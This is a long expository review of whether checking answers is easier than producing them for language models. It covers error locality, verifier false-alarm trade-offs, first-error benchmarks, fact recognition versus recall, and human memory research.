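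### What a certificate predicts

A short certificate guarantees that a program can check answers efficiently, and researchers often use such a program instead of a model to do the checking. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The models' answers often look plausible but break this rule at a single link, so a program checks every link.

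A program that checks certificates can label any number of candidate answers as right or wrong, which makes it easier to train a model to check. Razin and colleagues could generate labelled examples this way because valid cycles are easy to recognise. A certificate is therefore a better guide to how well a model could learn to check than to how well it checks now. On problems with certificates, a trained verifier should be able to keep improving on larger instances even where solving them remains infeasible. Without suitable training, a model may be worse at checking a Sudoku grid than at checking a school mathematics solution that has no short certificate.

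## Whether an error can be found in one place

An error is local when a small part of the answer is wrong and a verifier can see this without redoing the rest. A written solution to a school mathematics problem generally has no short certificate, but a verifier may still be able to reject a wrong solution quickly. If one line contains 33 + 33 = 56, the verifier doesn't need to read the others. Local errors might explain why checking helps on GSM8K and AIME.

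### Local and non-local errors

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers *n* from 1 to 100 make *n*(*n* + 1) divisible by 6. One of *n* and *n* + 1 is always even, so the product is divisible by 6 exactly when *n* or *n* + 1 is divisible by 3. Each condition holds for 33 values of *n*, and no *n* satisfies both, so the answer is 66. The table lists four ways to get it wrong.

| Error | The wrong solution | What a verifier has to look at |
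|---|---|---|
| False step | Finds both groups of 33, then writes 33 + 33 = 56 | That line |
| Missed case | Counts the 33 values where *n* is divisible by 3, then stops | Which cases the problem allows |
| Inconsistency between distant passages | Starts with the range 1 to 100, but later counts the 34 multiples of 3 from 0 to 100 | Both passages together |
| Wrong plan carried out correctly | Counts the 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 | The plan and the question |

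Only the false sum is local. In the other solutions, every line can be true when read by itself.

The wording of a solution can affect whether an error can be found in one place. If the solver who missed a case had written "so *n* must be divisible by 3", the omission would have become a false statement in one line. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) notes that the equations in a model's reasoning already give a verifier many small units to check. It suggests that future models could also state their assumptions, so that fewer steps need broader interpretation.

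*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which covers checking generated claims against source documents, warns that text elsewhere in a document may resolve an apparent contradiction in one passage. Conversely, sections of a long proof can each look plausible but fail when combined. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of many AI agents for research mathematics, therefore checks the whole argument for definitions that change between sections, earlier results used under the wrong assumptions, and omitted cases.

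Locality is a property of errors, not tasks, so using it to predict which tasks are easy to check requires assuming that solvers' errors on some tasks are mostly local. Whether they are depends partly on the solver, since when strong solvers make a mistake, they tend to make it early and then reason consistently from it.

### One flaw is enough to reject

The main argument for locality is that a solver must get everything right, while a verifier can reject a wrong answer after finding a single serious flaw. To accept a solution, the verifier still has to be satisfied with every step. *Stellar Colosseum* applies this rule when it combines several reviews of a proof, rejecting the proof if one reviewer finds a concrete fatal defect, however many others give general approval.

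The verifier still has to find that mistake. A probabilistically checkable proof would make many spot checks fail, but an ordinary solution may have just one bad line, so the verifier has to examine them all. Each correct step it examines is also a chance for a false alarm. If a solution has *n* steps and the verifier wrongly objects to each correct step with probability *f*, independently of the others, then

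TPR = (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a verifier rejects a solution if it flags any step, and it wrongly flags each correct step with an independent probability of 2%. It then accepts a correct 20-step solution with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so it rejects about a third of them. With 50 steps, it would accept only 36% of correct solutions. To accept 95% of correct 20-step solutions, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

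Now suppose a wrong solution contains one wrong step, which the verifier catches with probability *d*. It rejects the solution unless it misses that step and raises no false alarm on the others:

TNR = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1)

A verifier with a lower threshold for reporting an error will usually catch more errors and raise more false alarms. The table illustrates this with made-up rates for 20-step solutions from a solver that is right 60% of the time.

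| False alarms per correct step (*f*) | Chance of catching the wrong step (*d*) | TPR | TNR | Share of answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 85% | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The strictest verifier gives the most reliable accepted answers, but it discards nearly two thirds of the correct ones, so the solver needs more attempts. A verifier can also reject a wrong solution by luck. With *f* at 2% and *d* at 70%, it rejects about 10% of wrong solutions only because it misses the real error and then flags a correct step.

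In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A verifier that misinterprets a problem may flag several correct steps in one solution and none in the next. More correct solutions would then pass without a false alarm than the formula predicts.

The same trade-off arises when a verifier checks a whole solution repeatedly. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. If each check independently misses a flaw 30% of the time, all five miss it only 0.2% of the time. But a correct solution that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five 59% of the time. To remove such false alarms, the system can review each reported problem before the model revises its solution.

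*FinVerBench* (2026) reports an extreme case, though its verifier is a program that applies accounting rules to financial statements. The program caught 53% of errors. An extended version that checked 30 relationships caught every error but also flagged every correct statement, because the data lacked many items needed to make the totals agree.

### Benchmarks that ask for the first wrong step

Several benchmarks test whether a verifier can locate the first error in a solution. They use the first error because later steps may follow correctly from it, which makes it unclear whether those steps count as wrong.

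*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2 to five types of artificial problem. People without special expertise marked the first wrong step for four of the types and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth. A verifier must name exactly the right step or correctly report that there is no error.

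The best model, GPT-4, scored 39.8% when it gave one answer for the whole solution, 52.9% when it gave a verdict on each step, and 43.4% when it also reasoned in writing about each step. Across models, accuracy on solutions without errors was considerably lower when the model reasoned about each step than when it gave one answer for the whole solution. Tyen and colleagues suggest that false alarms accumulate because every extra call to the model is another chance to report a mistake. The overall scores reflect little of this drop because most of the solutions contain an error.

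von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with newer models. The table gives the percentage of solutions for which four models named the right location, along with the average number of steps. In the bracket problems, known as Dyck languages, the solver has to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order.

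| Problem type | Average steps | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |

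The two Qwen3 models are versions of the same model, and only the "Thinking" version reasons at length. They do equally well on solutions of about five steps, but the Thinking version does much better on longer ones. This suggests that long reasoning helps mainly with searching through many steps. Length can't be the only obstacle, however, because o3 does nearly as well on brackets as on arithmetic and has most trouble with word sorting. In the word-sorting example that Tyen and colleagues print, the wrong step leaves out one of four words, so a verifier has to compare it with an earlier line. Such omissions may explain the low scores if they are common, but the benchmark doesn't classify its errors. Since o3 dates from 2025, the best current models may have little room to improve on most of these problems.

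*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the same task for mathematics from school to olympiad level, using 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. A verifier's score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step, and the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini 87.9. Scores fell as the problems got harder. GPT-4o dropped from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and o1-mini dropped from 93.2 to 82.4.

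These scores don't measure locality directly. *ProcessBench* counts missing conditions and justifications as errors, so some labels assign a step number to an omission. The team also discarded about 30% of solutions because fewer than three of up to five experts agreed on a label. Many of these probably had errors without a clear location, so the benchmark may contain an unusually large share of local errors.

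*Hard2Verify* is harder than *ProcessBench*. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which are open-ended. Experts judged all 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. GPT-5 scored 69.7 for locating the first error, on the same scale as in *ProcessBench*, ahead of gpt-oss-120B at 60.6. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*, because weak verifiers accept almost every step of these solutions.

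GPT-5 scored higher, at 75.7, when it judged every step and the team took the first rejected step as its answer. The published averages imply that it accepted about 86% of flawless solutions and rejected about 94% of flawed ones, but identified the right first step in only about 68% of the flawed ones. So in roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 found an error but put it at the wrong step. That may be good enough for a filter, but a solver that relied on the reported location would often revise the wrong step.

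A higher reasoning setting also raised gpt-oss-120B's score for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among many short attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

More recent benchmarks focus on proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) examines whether formal verification can help locate the first error, and scores the overall verdict separately from the location. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 attempted proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians found 24 errors. Its procedure separately checks that the proof addresses the assigned problem, since a proof can be sound at every step and still establish something else.

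### Finding an error and confirming it

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate finding possible errors from judging them. Their system splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has a model list possible errors in each. The model then judges whether each listed error is unreal, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if the model judges even one error substantial often enough.

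On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging specific proposed errors than whole solutions. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen bad item a worse score than a randomly chosen good one was 0.90 for proposed errors and 0.68 for whole solutions, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the two figures cover different items, and many of the proposed errors may be easy to dismiss.

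The results for complete solutions are better evidence, because both methods judge the same solutions. Nie and colleagues adjusted each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On the research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b then rejected 35.9% of invalid solutions by voting over repeated verdicts and 58.0% with the two-part method. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, it rejected 38.4% and 70.4%, respectively. Extra votes eventually stopped helping, so the difference is unlikely to come from computation alone.

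If 5% of solutions were valid, experts checking the research-level proofs would read about 14 accepted solutions for each valid one with the voting method and about nine with the two-part method. The savings could be smaller in practice, because the team set the rejection thresholds using the same solutions it reported results on.

The advantage also depends on the model. On the *Hard2Verify* solutions, the two-part method raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 69.2% to 84.7% for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 82.9% to 85.7% for GPT-5-mini. Nie and colleagues chose weaker models because the latest ones might have been able to solve the problems themselves.

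These results support Paul Christiano's argument that confirming a particular flaw someone has reported is usually easier than finding it. Tyen and colleagues found something similar for correcting errors. PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers on the shuffled-objects problems when it was given the location of its first mistake, and 20.4% when it was given a random location.

### Small errors in nearly correct solutions

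An error confined to one place can also be easy to overlook. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested several model families on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed localised errors in nearly correct solutions.

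A verifier that is less accurate than the solver can still help, but the errors it misses count against the idea that locality makes checking easy. If only one line of a solution is wrong, a verifier that judges by overall impression is likely to accept the solution. Locality means that detecting one error is enough to reject the solution, but it doesn't ensure that the verifier will detect that error.

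*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models verified more accurately when they received explicit criteria. Such criteria can help a model find errors it would miss by reading line by line. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one grading prompt with an instruction to stop at the first wrong step, and another that lists missing cases, a flawed strategy and proving the wrong statement as errors.

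Verifiers may also overlook a flaw because the final answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, reasoning models were up to 49% less accurate at judging solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning than at solving the problems. People showed no such drop. The flaws included missing premises and circular reasoning. A verifier that solves the problem again and compares final answers would accept all these solutions. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained an error, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

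Verifiers can also overlook missing cases. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to prove a claim by cases but left one out. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, although the human experts marked it as incomplete.

### Locality and difficulty

No study appears to have varied whether errors can be found in one place while holding difficulty fixed. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*. They gave three models questions that require combining several facts, along with all the evidence needed, and collected 2,598 responses. Human annotators judged whether the evidence and earlier steps supported each step, and whether the reasoning as a whole answered the question and led to the submitted answer.

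In 145 responses, every step had support but the reasoning as a whole failed. For example, one model had to say whether *Moonstruck* or *Please Give* had the director who was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, then answered *Please Give*.

The team tested three existing tools that check claims against evidence, adjusting each to flag at most 5% of sound responses. The highest detection rate was 40.8% for flawed responses with an unsupported step, but only 11.0% for the 145 flawed responses without one.

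The tools look for unsupported claims, and the reasoning in these responses contains none, so this doesn't show that non-local errors are inherently harder to catch. A judge that compared the reasoning with the question caught 66.7% of the cases in which the model had pursued the wrong target. A judge that compared the reasoning with the submitted answer caught 56.5% of cases like the film example. The rule-based program in *FinVerBench* caught every mismatch between separate financial statements because it had rules for them, but it caught only 31% of arithmetic errors. The distance between two conflicting passages may matter little if the verifier is set up to compare them.

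Evidence from models' own reasoning is also hard to interpret because checks of the whole solution come after checks of individual steps, so they can catch only the errors that those missed. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 step checks and 6.1 whole-solution checks per piece of reasoning. The step checks often corrected mistakes before the model reached an answer, while earlier studies had found that most whole-solution checks merely repeat the original answer.

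Checking is plausibly easier when an error can be found in one place, but no study has yet isolated this effect. A direct test could start from a correct solution and create two wrong versions of about the same length that reach the same wrong answer, one with a false step and the other with a missing case. This would keep the problem and its difficulty the same. If verifiers accepted the same share of correct solutions throughout, a difference in how often they rejected the two versions would show how much the kind of error matters.

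## Dependence on knowledge stored in the model

A verifier can detect the mistake in "33 + 33 = 56" from the text alone, but to reject "Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda" without documents, it has to know that the band first played at the Boardwalk club. One hypothesis is that checking has no advantage over producing an answer when the answer is a remembered fact, because both require the same fact. Lu and colleagues explain their small gains on CSQA, GPQA and MMLU this way.

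### No gain on trivia questions

Song and colleagues made this prediction and tested it on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each model answered every question 128 times and then scored its own answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". The team kept either the highest-scoring answers to each question or all answers above a fixed score. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 models and, for comparison, the gains on GSM8K from the same kind of quick verdict.

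| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy on Natural Questions (%) | Gain from highest-scoring answers (points) | Gain from fixed cut-off (points) | Gain from highest-scoring answers on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.51 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 3.39 |
| 1.5B | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.27 |
| 7B | 29.09 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 4.66 |
| 72B | 41.45 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 2.38 |

On the factual questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, although all of them gained on arithmetic. The older Qwen-1.5 and Llama-2 models ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.8 on the factual questions.

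These figures fit the hypothesis, but they have two possible causes. The model may be unable to recognise a right answer, or it may never have written one for the verifier to find. The GV-gap is near zero in both cases, so an experimenter can only tell them apart by showing the model a right answer that it didn't write.

### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts so that they knew exactly how much each model had read about them. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The facts cover politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, and the researchers put each into ten differently worded sentences. They trained two models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

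After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and to judge proposed cures. Neither kind of question appeared in the training data. They asked for each judgment both as "is the answer correct?" and as "is the answer incorrect?", so that a tendency to agree would not improve a model's score.

All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. For a while, a model's judgments were well above chance even though it could name almost none of the answers. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

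The team then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts, but the accuracy of their verdicts fell more slowly and levelled off higher. This plateau was higher for larger models and for models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence about a fact and continued training. When asked to state the fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The team calls this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news seldom includes one either.

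These results contradict the strict form of the hypothesis, but the test of whether models reject false statements was fairly easy. The false statements the team describes pair an invented cure with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could reject these without having learned which invented disease Hoibalbali cures, because its training data mentions malaria many times but never with that name. Pairing the cure with another of the invented diseases would be a stricter test.

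### One fact at three levels of exposure

Davidson and colleagues suggest that verdicts come first because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a series of tokens, any of which can be wrong. A simple calculation illustrates how much the number of alternatives can matter, though it doesn't describe what happens inside a transformer.

Suppose a model can name any of a million and one drugs as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and chooses each with a probability proportional to the strength of its association with the disease. Hoibalbali has strength *s*, which grows with training, and every other drug has strength 1. Then

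probability of naming Hoibalbali = *s* / (*s* + 1,000,000)

Now suppose the model has to choose between Hoibalbali and one other drug by the same rule. Then

probability of choosing Hoibalbali = *s* / (*s* + 1)

| Exposure | Strength (*s*) | Names the cure | Picks it over one other drug | Names it at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Some | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 12% |
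| Much | 10,000,000 | 91% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With almost no exposure, the model can neither name nor recognise the cure. With some exposure, it recognises the cure nearly every time but hardly ever names it, because the million other drugs together still outweigh Hoibalbali. With a lot of exposure, it can do both.

The other two findings follow from the same numbers. If later training on other subjects reduces Hoibalbali's strength from 10 million to 10,000, the model names it only 1% of the time but still picks it over another drug 99.99% of the time. If an update instead gives a new drug a strength of a billion and leaves Hoibalbali at 10 million, the model names the new drug 99% of the time. But both drugs are far more strongly associated with the disease than any other, so a verifier that accepts every strong association will accept both.

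### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies that make GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 knows how often a given fact appeared in the models' training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used three kinds of record that get very different amounts of press coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery. The records run from 2002 to 2024, a period in which the web grew a great deal. To make false candidates, they changed index values by up to 2%, scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

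The models passed through the three stages in the expected order. For older events they often could neither judge nor answer, or could judge better than they could answer, while for recent events they could do both. They reached the last stage earliest for the share index and later for basketball, and never fully reached it for the lottery.

The size of the gap is harder to establish. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT 5.4 answers 45% of the questions and judges 73% of the candidates correctly, a gap of 28 points that isn't corrected for chance. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts, uses them equally well for answering and judging, and guesses at random when judging facts it doesn't know. Its balanced accuracy is then (1 + *k*)/2. The table compares this with the published averages over the three kinds of record, all in percent and with reasoning effort set to low.

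| Model | Answers correctly | Accepts true candidates | Rejects false candidates | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy expected from the same knowledge plus coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
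| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 68 |

Every model scores within about two points of what coin tosses would give, except GPT 5.4 nano, which scores lower. On average, then, these models show no sign of recognising more facts than they can state. Davidson and colleagues also conclude that the gap between judging and answering is wider in smaller models. The raw gap is wider, but coin tosses would produce that too, because a model that knows fewer facts gets more of its verdicts right by luck.

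The averages hide a real gap between checking and solving in the middle stage. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, so tossing a coin whenever it didn't know the score would give a balanced accuracy of 75%. It actually reached 84%, accepting 80% of the true scores and rejecting 88% of the false ones. Poor verdicts elsewhere must offset this advantage in the averages, probably on the lottery. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false lottery numbers in 40% of cases.

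Even the nine extra points on basketball may come partly from rough knowledge. A model that has stored only the fact that the home team won easily can't give the score, but it can reject a candidate in which the home team lost. Refusals also affect the comparison, because GPT 5.4 nano declined to answer most questions about the less covered records and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, while no model refused to give a verdict.

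How often models reject a false candidate also depends on which candidate they are shown. In a further test with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, the team asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. Some false candidates were random songs from the top ten, and others had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would reject a candidate were about 40% lower for songs that had held the same rank, and the models did worst with songs from the week before or after. This resembles the smaller models' acceptance of outdated answers.

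### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the facts in Natural Questions are so well covered that models can both state and recognise them. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A mixture of facts a model knows thoroughly and facts it doesn't know at all would fit the results better, since neither kind produces a gap.

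The source of the candidates probably matters too. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, while Song and colleagues used only answers the model had written itself. In the example above, a model with some exposure almost always recognises Hoibalbali as the cure, but has only a 12% chance of naming it even once in 128 attempts. If the model had to write its own candidates, the right answer would therefore rarely be among them for it to recognise.

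In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured both situations on the same questions. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the writers of books. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. To judge the answers, the team used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They trained the probe on other questions so that it couldn't learn the tested facts during training.

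A single answer was correct 21.2% of the time on average. When the probe chose from the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. When the team added the right answer to the candidates wherever the model had failed to produce it, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

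So the models hold information about some facts that they almost never output. But the absence of right answers only partly explains why filtering helps so little. A right answer was among the 1,000 answers for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked one for just over half of these. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model reached the remaining right answers by guessing. For those questions the original hypothesis seems to hold, since a model that hasn't stored the fact can't distinguish a lucky guess from its other guesses.

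A probe can also use information that may not affect the model's verdicts, so the team tried a plain verification prompt, with the probability of the word "True" as the score. For each question, they calculated the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scored higher. The verification prompt ranked answers better than the model's own probability of writing them for all three models and all four types of fact, though not as well as the probe.

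One question is which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table lists the scores from Gemma 2 9B for six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 |
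| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 |

As a solver, the model answers BMW about three times in four. As a verifier, it gives high scores to both correct answers, including "Volvo Buses", which it never wrote, but it also scores the wrong answers BMW and BMW Group above 0.9. Accepting everything above 0.5 would let through both correct answers and two of the four wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. This filter would hardly improve the model's results, because it would still accept BMW, the model's most common answer, and the model almost never answers Stellantis, which it confidently rejects.

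A model's own answers are also harder for it to check than supplied ones, because the wrong answers it writes are the ones it finds most convincing. An experimenter's false candidates may include many it would never consider. A different verifier may know facts the solver lacks, as GPT-4o probably did when it filtered other models' answers on MMLU-Pro.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

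Whether a model can state a fact depends on more than exposure. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text that comes before a fact in its article and asked it to supply the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded in most of eight attempts. They then asked ordinary questions about the same facts without the text.

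GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not answer questions about 26–34% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For the most visited fifth, it had stored 99.5% of the facts and could directly recall 84.6% of those.

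Recall also depended on the direction of the question. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where the band first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts when asked directly and 74.0% in reverse. When the models chose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

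A supplied answer may help here because a verifier given the reverse question and the candidate "Oasis" has both names and can test the statement in the order the model learned it. The comparison does not prove this, since the three false options may have been easier to rule out for the reverse questions.

Reasoning also helps the solver state facts that it otherwise fails to state. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, and that GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three models and drew up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models answered more of the questions correctly at least once, and in one case nearly twice as many.

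Part of this effect doesn't depend on what the model writes. Compared with no reasoning, replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length still raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one dataset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The real reasoning worked better, apparently because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. However, a false statement in the reasoning made a false answer more likely.

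Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, saw no improvement in answers when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 from low to medium. The models already reasoned a little at the low setting, so they may already have gained most of the benefit. Related facts are also unlikely to help a model recall a lottery number. The extra effort did change the verdicts. GPT 5.4 mini accepted more of the true candidates (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer of the false ones (43%, down from 54%).

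How much easier it is to check a fact than to state it depends on how the solver works. A solver that answers at once fails to recall many stored facts that a verifier could recognise, and reasoning well before answering reduces that number. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions and found that by default they did not recall facts as well as they could, but that further training could improve their recall.

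### Comparing an answer with a document

These results all concern models that work from memory. A verifier that can read a document saying "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali" does not need to have learned the fact. It has to find the sentence and compare it with the candidate answer, so its success depends on reading accurately.

The solver benefits from the document too. When the document is a single page, copying out the name is about as easy as confirming it. In a large collection, checking is easier because the verifier can search for the disease and the proposed cure together, while the solver can search only for the disease. If the solver also cites the passage where it found the answer, the verifier can go straight to that passage, which works much like a short certificate.

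Such a passage proves only that the claim appears in the document, which may be wrong or out of date, although a date on the document can help a verifier choose between an old answer and a new one. Rejecting a false answer can take more work than confirming a true one, because a document that doesn't mention Hoibalbali isn't evidence that the drug fails to work. Davidson and colleagues add that searching takes extra computation, that language models write a growing share of the available documents, and that a model still has to judge which retrieved answers to trust.

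Reading can also be unreliable. The tools that Chu and colleagues tested had all the evidence but still missed most of the flawed responses with an unsupported step.

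## Recognition and recall in human memory as an analogy

Davidson and colleagues compare a language model generating a fact to a person recalling it, and a model verifying a fact to a person recognising it. The comparison makes it less surprising that a model can accept Hoibalbali as a cure before it can name the drug. But memory researchers have known since at least 1973 that people sometimes recall words they have just failed to recognise. Whether recognition is easier than recall depends on the cues and on the false items.

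### Four memory tests

Suppose someone studies a list of word pairs that includes wax–CANDLE, and has to remember the words in capitals. The table shows four ways to test this person's memory.

| Test | What the person receives | What the person does | Closest task for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | A blank sheet | Writes down all the words they remember, in any order | Listing what it knows about a topic |
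| Cued recall | "wax" | Supplies the word that went with it | Answering an open question |
| Yes/no recognition | "candle" | Says whether it was on the list | Judging one candidate answer |
| Forced-choice recognition | "candle" and "lantern" | Says which of them was on the list | Choosing between candidate answers |

Wilson and Criss (2017) describe cued recall as a hybrid, because the person receives a cue, as in recognition, but has to produce the word, as in free recall. An open question to a model is also cued recall. In "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?", the disease's name is the cue, and the model has to produce the cure.

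A good cue can matter more than the type of test. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, people who had learned pairs of words recalled the second word of a pair, given the first, better than they recognised it. Without the first words, according to the article, they would certainly have recalled fewer words than they recognised. The everyday impression that recognition is easier may therefore come largely from cases where the cue for recall is weak.

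### Recall as a search followed by recognition

Walter Kintsch in 1970, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower in 1972, proposed theories in which recall has two stages. A person searches memory for candidate words, then decides whether each one was on the list. If the search finds the right word with probability *g*, and the person recognises it with probability *r*, then

probability of recall = *g* × *r*

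In generate-recognise theory, people recall a word by finding it in memory and then recognising it, so their recall rate can't exceed their recognition rate. Someone who finds 70% of the words and recognises 80% of those recalls 56%, but would recognise 80% if an experimenter supplied them all. The theory also predicts that people will recognise every word they can recall.

A system that samples answers from a language model and keeps those a verifier accepts works in these two stages. A model that answers directly skips the second stage, so it might reject its own answer if asked to judge it.

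Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson tested the theory in a 1973 experiment, which *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes. People studied pairs of a cue and a target, such as whisky–WATER, knowing that the cue might help them later. They then saw a new word closely associated with each target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind, which often included the target. When asked to circle any words they recognised as targets, they circled only 24% of the targets they had written. When they saw the original cues, they recalled 63% of the targets. The two percentages don't cover the same set of words, because the 24% leaves out targets that people never wrote down, but the difference is large.

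Tulving and Thomson explained this by encoding specificity, the principle that a cue works only if it matches what the person stored when studying the word. Someone who reads "whisky–WATER" stores water as something to drink. If "lake" later makes them think of water to swim in, they may not recognize "water" as the word from the list.

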